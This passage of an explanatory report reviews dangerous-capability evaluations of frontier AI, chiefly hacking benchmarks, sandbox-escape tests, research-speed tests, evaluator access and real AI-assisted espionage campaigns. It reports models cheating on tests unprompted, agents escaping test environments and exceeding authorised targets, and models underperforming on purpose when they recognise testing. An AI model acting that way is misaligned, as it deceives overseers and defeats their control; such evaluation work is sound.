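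Persuasion is more plausibly an extreme risk when it targets a few well-placed people than when it targets whole populations, at least with present models. The large experiments mostly involve paid volunteers who lose little by changing their minds. An engineer deciding whether to approve a model's code has more expertise and more reason to be suspicious, but may also have come to trust the model after working with it every day for months.

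## Hands-on tests of hacking and AI research

Tests of hacking can come closer to the real task than tests of biology or persuasion can. Testers can install a real web browser on an isolated computer, let a model attack it, and have a program check whether the attack worked. Nobody gets hurt if the isolation holds, and the result doesn't depend on an expert's opinion.

Testers have made the tasks harder as models have improved. The main kinds, roughly in order of difficulty, are:

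- Capture-the-flag puzzles: the model breaks into a small, deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag.
- Known flaws: the model learns of a flaw that the maintainers of real software have already fixed, and has to build a working attack on the old version.
- Simulated networks: the model carries out a long attack that takes it from one computer to the next.
- Zero-days: the model searches current software for flaws that its maintainers don't know about and haven't fixed, while experts supervise.

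According to AISI, models in 2023 could complete cyber tasks that suit an apprentice with less than a year's experience. In 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience.

### Puzzle scores and repeated attempts

The scores of OpenAI's models on the company's own capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the puzzles as saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the test to tell them apart.

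A score of 76% doesn't mean that the model solved three quarters of the puzzles at the first try. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each puzzle and reported "pass@12", the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. If a model has the same chance p of success on every try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

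pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 30% chance of success on each try has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, chance of failing four times in a row, so its pass@4 is about 76%. With twelve tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is almost 99%.

The formula can also convert a pass@12 score into a success rate per try. If all of OpenAI's puzzles were equally hard, a pass@12 of 27% would mean a success rate of about 2.6% on each try, and 76% would mean about 11%. The better model's rate would be about four times higher, but it would still fail on almost nine tries out of ten.

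Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so this conversion is only a rough guide. Suppose a model solves half the puzzles 60% of the time and never solves the others. It averages 30% on a single try, but four tries raise its score only to 49%, because extra tries don't help with puzzles it can't solve.

Whether the single-try score or the repeated-try score matters more depends on the attack. A criminal searching a private copy of some software for flaws can fail many times unnoticed, but someone attacking a closely watched network may set off an alarm at the first mistake. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's security research site, points out that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit (the code or input that turns a flaw into an attack), so reliability is often critical.

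### Turning a known flaw into an attack

In many older tests, a model passed if it could crash a program by triggering a flaw. But an attacker usually wants to control the program, which is much harder than crashing it.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of getting from a flaw to full control into 16 steps in five stages. It tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. For each flaw, the model receives a short description and the maintainers' fix, which shows where the problem was. A program checks every step using secret values that change each time, so a model cannot pass by falsely claiming success or reusing an old answer.

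The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts. A sandbox confines a program, or part of one, to limit the damage a flaw in it can do.

| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
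| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 at triggering the flaw and by 18 to 0 at the last stage, a complete attack. A test that stopped at triggering the flaw would therefore have shown only a moderate lead. GPT-5.5 did complete one attack when it worked through OpenAI's own coding tool.

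OpenAI scores ExploitBench over five attempts instead of three. For each flaw, it counts the steps the model completed in at least one attempt and divides by 16, then averages the results over all 41 flaws. If any attempt ends with the model running code of its choice, that flaw counts as 16 out of 16. Because of partial credit, a model that fully exploited 20 flaws and completed eight steps on each of the other 21 would score 74%, despite finishing fewer than half the attacks.

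*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). The model starts with an input that triggers a flaw, and gets no credit unless it retrieves a secret that it can reach only by running unauthorised code. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to confirm that the model used the assigned flaw.

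With two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120, or about 17% and 13%. These percentages understate what the models could do, partly because some of the flaws can never lead to a full attack. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that about 60% to 70% of the flaws are exploitable. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

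Mythos Preview also retrieved the secret 226 times and GPT-5.5 210 times, many more than they got credit for. In the uncredited cases, they had usually found a different, more useful flaw nearby. Rejecting these attacks makes sense for comparing models on the same task. But an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, and the two models were nearly equal when every retrieval is counted.

However, Wang and colleagues ran the main test with several standard defences switched off, some of them decades old. When they repeated the successful attacks with the defences on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

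The time limit also affected the strongest models most. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 flaws, nearly all of them within half an hour. Mythos Preview was still solving more after two hours, and its total had not clearly levelled off when researchers extended the limit to six hours.

### Contamination and shortcuts

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. It exploited each of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice in at least one of five attempts. A model that succeeded on 60% of its attempts would solve about 99% of such tasks within five, so a model can score 100% even if many of its attempts fail.

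OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the result. Maintainers publish the flaws they fix, and security researchers write about them, so a newer model may have seen much of this material in training. In one task, Astra failed to build a working exploit from the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different flaw in V8, attacked the program through that one, and got full marks. ExploitGym's judge should have rejected this attempt. Knowledge of old flaws is dangerous where people haven't updated their software, but it doesn't show how well a model deals with new ones.

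OpenAI therefore built its own version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra ran code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks. Memory of published flaws cannot explain these discoveries, so Astra's improvement over Sol is probably real, even if its perfect score on the older test is not a fair measure of it.

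The refreshed set has only 20 flaws, so each one accounts for five percentage points of the score. A model trained a few months later may have read about all of them, so someone has to keep replacing them.

Writing new software for a test avoids the problem for longer. In SRE-Bench, which OpenAI first used with Astra, models must work out how programs function without seeing their source code. The test has 262 tasks based on 19 programs that its creators developed privately. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four tries, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks were equally hard, a 70% success rate on each try would produce Astra's score. The test will be of little use for measuring later models unless developers report success rates on single tries.

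Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, that had been exploited in real thefts. The thefts became public only after the models' training data ended. Given eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview broke into all 12 and took a simulated $35 million. The dollar figure depends heavily on how much money a few contracts held, so the number of contracts broken into is a better measure of skill.

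Models can also inflate their scores by breaking the rules of a test. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat in its cyber tests. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the rate of attempts ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and that nobody had prompted the models to cheat. If a tester doesn't notice, a model can get credit for a difficult attack when it only found a weakness in the test. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used for Astra keeps the model offline, which blocks some of these shortcuts and lowers the risk of harm outside the test.

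### Attacks on simulated networks

To take over a network, an attacker must complete many steps in the right order. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from exploring it to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

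Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but AISI's results show that a developer can change a model's abilities without announcing a new model.

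These networks are easier to attack than well-run real ones because no staff are watching for intruders and a model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it initial access. Many real organisations have networks like that, but the tests cannot show how the model would do against a bank's security team. AISI has since tried a new simulated network, and during that exercise some AI agents took harmful actions outside the simulation.

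Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, has its own set of ten long attack scenarios. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 59% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. It takes a large set of shorter tasks, records or estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or a factor of almost 6 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5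 then did better than either trend predicted.

By that point the test had too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. To keep results comparable, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text they read and write) per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length. In the network tests, the limit was 100 million tokens, and the best models were still improving when they reached it, so an attacker who paid for more tokens could get further.

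Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier at hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and about as good at network attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. That is a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the gap stays this small, restricting access to a skilled hacking model gives defenders about half a year before anyone can download a similar one.

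### Zero-days in real software

In the most demanding tests, the model attacks current software that nobody has deliberately weakened, and there may be no flaw to find. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened with extra defences against attack. OpenAI's security experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents.

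After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI says the finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox and could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and use one to gain privileges it should not have had.

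Irregular's results look less dramatic. It gave Astra 226 challenges based on current software and hardware. Each challenge had a goal, but no flaw had been planted for Astra to find. Some required a zero-day (a previously unknown flaw), while others could be solved with a known one. Astra solved 86 of the challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Irregular's predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
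|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular did not predict very accurately what a model would find difficult. More importantly, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI published this finding in the same document where it announced that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI used its own results to classify Astra as Critical, a level that concerns zero-day attacks on "many" hardened systems or new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

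The two sets of results can both be right. Irregular's browser challenge ran with the browser's sandbox switched off, so Astra's attack would have needed a way past the sandbox to work on an ordinary computer. OpenAI's experts required Astra to get past it. OpenAI also ran dozens of agents for more than a day with access to the web, while Irregular's tests had no public internet. Much greater resources may let a model succeed at a target where it would otherwise fail.

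OpenAI's tests show that Astra can defeat at least two hardened products. Irregular's tests are a better guide to how often it succeeds across a wide range of targets, but they included only seven challenges in the top class, Elite. If Astra had a 20% chance of solving each Elite challenge, it would fail all seven about 21% of the time (0.8^7). Its failure to solve any of them therefore rules out routine success on such targets, but it could still succeed occasionally.

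On this evidence, Astra can break into some very well-protected software given enough time and computing power, but not dependably. Two products are not "many", so OpenAI's classification rests partly on judgement and on its other tests. OpenAI has reasonably withheld the products' names because the flaws may still be open, so outsiders cannot check how well protected the products were. Even OpenAI's experts noticed only after the first success that their browser was missing some defences.

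Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, uses software much like what OpenAI runs around its own models. Its 22 targets include programs that read files and programs that control what leaves a network, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. OpenAI doesn't rely on any of these programs alone to contain a model, but Astra's result suggests that the first layer of containment is much weaker than it was a generation earlier.

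### Exploiting flaws and finding them

To use a zero-day, an attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and a model may improve more at one of these skills than the other. Epoch AI looked at the two skills separately when it reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026.

There was clear evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because they relied on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated.

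The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. These organisations were suddenly searching much harder, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

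The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were unimpressed by Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws, since the maintainers had used several of them. That is plausible, but curl is also one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it may have had almost no flaws left for even a much better model to find.

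Mythos Preview had a more certain advantage in telling real flaws from imaginary ones. A model that can build a working exploit can prove that a flaw is real and show how serious it is. This can spare maintainers from checking hundreds of doubtful reports by hand.

To measure a gain in finding flaws, testers would need to give two models the same code and budget. Irregular's comparison, which used the same set of challenges for both models, comes fairly close. Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and its successes cost roughly a third as much. This is better evidence of progress in finding flaws than the surge in reports during Project Glasswing, but it covers OpenAI's models, so it doesn't settle the question about Mythos Preview.

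Such tests are hard to score. OpenAI uses SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in browser engines, to test whether models can find flaws. It found that the public grading program could not reliably distinguish the intended flaw from others, so it now has an AI agent investigate the cause of each crash. This makes the score more accurate but also dependent on another model's judgement.

### Tests of AI research

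A model that speeds up AI research could lead to every other dangerous capability sooner, leaving developers less time to prepare. Much of this research, like hacking, is done on a computer, so developers can test models on real examples of the work.

OpenAI tested Astra on several parts of a researcher's job. In the debugging test, the model had to find the causes of 41 real problems in OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. For six of these problems, it had to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. Astra scored 78% (32 of 41), better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability.

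In a training test called NanoGPT, the model has one specialised processor and must find the fastest way to train a small language model to a set standard. The score is the share of training time it saves:

(baseline time − new time) ÷ baseline time

The best human solution scores 72%, meaning it takes 28% of the original time, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. In other tests, models must write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, improve an existing open-weight model within five hours, or enter machine-learning competitions.

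These tests are going out of date, much like the hacking puzzles. OpenAI had already moved away from a programming test that was close to saturation and a set of research problems, some of which turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions. It also replaced many of the competition tasks with new ones from 2025 and 2026, but the revised set is again nearing saturation.

A harder problem is that each task gives the model a clear goal and a score to work towards, whereas researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and may wait weeks to learn whether an idea works at full scale. OpenAI cautions that success at NanoGPT doesn't show that a model could design and run the training of a frontier model. Scores on the five tests could overstate or understate how much a model would speed up a laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI placed Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,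 in its High tier for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes.

Researchers can instead measure how fast AI is progressing overall. If models are doing more and more of the research, and doing it well, progress should start to speed up. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that models can complete, using a method similar to AISI's. AISI calculated from METR's results that this length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. The difference is too small to show that progress has sped up.

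This approach doesn't depend on guessing which research skills matter, but it cannot identify the cause of a change. Progress might accelerate because AI is doing the research, or because companies have bought more computing power and hired more people. It is also slow to give a warning. In May 2026, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the start of a faster trend or a single jump, and it would need results from several more models to find out. If AI research were speeding up, those models would already be in use by the time the trend was clear.

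## What a low test score can show

Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI reported two such attacks after giving the model far greater resources. Someone who saw only Irregular's results could have concluded that Astra lacked an ability it had. A score shows what a model managed with the prompts, tools and computing power the testers gave it. It is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, provided the successes don't come from contamination or cheating.

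### How much more effort brings out

Testers who want better performance from a model often start by changing the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test that uses unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard program that carried forward only the notes the model saved. With a program that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9%, at less than three quarters of the cost. The games don't test a dangerous ability, but hacking tests run on similar software, so changing that software could raise scores there too.

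More computing power also raises scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the best models can complete hacking tasks that would take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Attackers could easily afford such budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. A gain that large could take a model past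 a threshold it had seemed well below.

Extra computing power doesn't help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow.

| Test | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
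| FrontierMath (12 problems) | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual limit, but on AISI's hacking puzzles, none of the ten models tested had levelled off even at 50 million tokens. One likely reason is that a model can check for itself whether an attack worked. When McFadyen and colleagues let models keep answering questions from Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 25.2 points above the first attempt if the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points if they weren't. Someone growing cells in a laboratory, by contrast, may wait days to learn whether a model's advice was good. Tests with small token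 budgets therefore probably underestimate models' ability more in hacking than in biology.

The way testers mark an attempt can also lower a score. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, but the model often cheated. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

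### Refusals and further training

A model's refusal to answer can completely hide an ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studied gpt-oss before OpenAI released it as an open-weight model. On one written biology test, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored higher than human experts on the same test.

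The first result was useless as a measure of ability, and anyone with the weights could also have trained the model further. For a model whose weights stay private, a helpful-only version shows what a person could do with it if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights. The helpful-only version is sometimes the weaker one (Astra's scored slightly lower on the human protein test), so it makes sense to test both.

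Wallace and colleagues then tried to train gpt-oss as a skilled attacker might, assuming the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing power but could not build such a model from scratch. Even after this training, gpt-oss remained worse than experts at correcting laboratory protocols. It also did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold. Taking the most common of many answers to each question did not improve its results. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

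These low scores are much better evidence of limited ability than a low score from a single attempt, because the researchers worked hard to raise them and failed. But they reflect only the methods available in mid-2025, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights if someone later finds a better method.

Testers have to stop somewhere, and one developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, says they should match their effort to the resources of the attackers in each threat model. That rule is sensible if testers also allow for falling prices, which will give the same attackers more computing power next year. AISI suggests plotting the score against the budget. If the line is still rising when the test stops, the model could have scored higher with a larger budget. A flat line is more reassuring, although a new tool might still raise the score.

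### What zero successes can rule out

Even with good elicitation, a model may fail by chance. As with the hacking puzzles, a model with success rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of failing n independent tries in a row. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tries, all failures | Highest compatible success rate |
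|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger numbers of tries, 3 divided by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer. A model with a true success rate of 9.5% would still fail all thirty tries one time in twenty. Thirty failures don't make 9.5% the likely rate, and the true rate may well be zero. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five tries per task in each version of their experiment, which is enough to compare averages over many tasks but too few to show much about any single task that a model failed.

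A success rate too low to show up in a test can still matter once a model is widely used. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 tries. A test of 30 tries would have a 97% chance of recording no successes, but a million tries would produce about 1,000. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If one in a million of them attempted the task once a week, there would be about 700 weekly attempts and about a 50% chance that at least one succeeded. If the success rate were 9.5%, about 67 of those 700 attempts would succeed.

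Success at one of these tasks would not itself be a disaster, since an attacker would still have to get past the safeguards and complete the other steps. But testing alone cannot rule out such low success rates. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million failures in a row. At $10 an attempt, that would cost $30 million for a single task. Repeating one test therefore cannot meet the burden of proof, whichever side should carry it.

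Repeating a test also doesn't correct a poor setup. If testers had run The Last Ones a thousand times with a limit of 10 million tokens, every attempt would presumably have failed, and the formula would have put the success rate below 0.3%. That estimate would have been correct for 10 million tokens but far too low for an attacker with 100 million, because Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts at the higher limit.

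Counting partial progress makes a failed test more informative. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the same network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to AISI. Both models would have scored zero on a test that counted only complete attacks.

### The limits listed in 2023

Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that dangerous-capability evaluations would miss some risks, and gave six reasons. Most of the problems they described have since appeared, at least in part.

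Shevlane and colleagues were concerned that a model might gain abilities from tools that appear after its release, or that society might be less resilient than expected. New tools have become routine. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about always-on agents built on the model. No AI-related disaster has yet tested society's resilience on the scale Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

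Shevlane and colleagues also expected testers to overlook some threats. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing an impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope, but only after its own agents had got out of a test environment in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reports that in the new test GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. Anthropic had its own incidents, caused by a test environment with live internet access. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found them only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that tests could themselves cause harm, but developers had not turned the warning into adequate checks.

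The gains from larger budgets and further training make hidden abilities the best documented of the six problems. Bengio and colleagues and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) report that models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, or underperform on purpose.

The evidence on sudden gains is mixed. Shevlane and colleagues recognised that some abilities might appear only at larger scale, so tests of smaller models would give no warning of them. Hacking ability has since grown faster than AISI predicted, and a single new model was the first to complete an attack on The Last Ones. But the number of steps completed had been rising for more than a year, so the ability developed less suddenly than the pass-or-fail result suggests. The token budget also affects how fast progress looks. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than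 with 2.5 million.

It is harder to observe from outside when a developer overtrusts tests and releases a risky model because it did well in them. Developers have sometimes done the opposite and added safeguards because the tests were inconclusive. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability. Readers who saw only the first version might have trusted those results too much.

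The remaining problem was that too few outside organisations could test models properly. More can now, but what they can learn depends on what developers let them see.

### What outside evaluators need and what they get

An outside evaluator who sees a model fail has to work out why. A helpful-only version of the model shows whether the cause was a refusal, the model's raw reasoning may show where it went wrong, and more time lets the evaluator fix a faulty test and rerun it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

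| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Ask questions and see answers and raw reasoning; use helpful-only versions; switch filters off | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data; see the probabilities behind its choice of words | See and change the model's internal workings |
| Information | Outline of the training data, safeguards and internal results | Detailed account of the developer's test methods | Full internal test reports and transcripts |
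| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Clear jumps in ability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues take the 20 days from the European Union's Code of Practice, which they read as requiring at least Level 1. In practice, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than any customer. If such an evaluator finds nothing dangerous, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

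A few organisations get much more access. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the model's raw reasoning, information about internal incidents and a version without safeguards. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided raw reasoning from their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

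As a condition of this access, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR accepts no payment for such work, although companies provide access and tokens. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer's goodwill for its next evaluation, which Brundage and colleagues see as a potential conflict of interest.

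Security is one of developers' two main reasons for limiting access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, weaknesses in the safeguards or information that helps someone reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work through a controlled connection or on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers, and that other industries protect secrets with confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts. This answer is convincing for the first two levels of access but less so for Level 3, because no outside evaluator had tried that kind of access on a closed model by January 2026, and some of the tools that would make it safer don't yet work well at scale.

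The other reason is that outside testing takes up staff time, and 20 business days is four weeks in which a competitor may release its own model. The developer may also keep changing the model, leaving the evaluator to test an outdated version. Standard terms and a dedicated contact person would save some of the staff time, and evaluators could prepare their tests on earlier versions. Some delay would remain, but that seems acceptable when a release depends partly on the evaluator finding nothing.

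Neither reason justifies keeping quiet about how much access an evaluator had. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit details of the methods and sometimes don't name the outside evaluators. A developer can say how long an evaluator had, and whether it tested a helpful-only version, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

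## Incidents and misuse in the real world

Most tests leave out the people who would misuse a model, the defenders who would try to stop them, and often the safeguards on the released product. Misuse against a real target involves all three, so incidents can show whether the abilities that testers measure help attackers.

Developers' reports of misuse are a poor guide to how often it happens. Developers learn about misuse from the accounts they catch, so they probably know more about careless attackers than careful ones. Each company also sees only the use of its own models. For example, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. Making such tools may be the most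 common misuse or just the easiest to recognise.

Real incidents also have no control group. When a hacker uses a model to break into a company, nobody knows whether the same hacker would have got in without the model.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of hacking with AI is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

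Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as starting an attack or deciding which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and deciding to attack. The person's share of the time was at most about 14%.

The model also made mistakes that wasted the group's time. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably a smaller obstacle now, since newer models do much better in hacking tests.

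Outsiders have had little to check this account against, because Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces that other defenders could look for, and did not show how it calculated the 80% to 90% figure. It says it inferred the model's role from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second. No person works that fast, but hackers used automated tools long before language models, so speed alone doesn't show how much of the judgement came from the model. The campaign is good evidence that a model can carry out much of a real attack, but weak evidence of uplift, because a well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations anyway.

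Anthropic's September 2026 report describes more groups working in this way. One, which it links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A criminal group took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. Anthropic estimates uplift in these cases by how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth, again without a comparison group.

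The attackers in that report used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, and deceptive emails, and none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step. A model can therefore help people do serious damage without the skills that the hardest hacking tests measure, such as finding zero-days or running a long attack alone. Those skills may still matter most for extreme risks, since all these cases were far smaller in scale.

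### Influence campaigns and their reach

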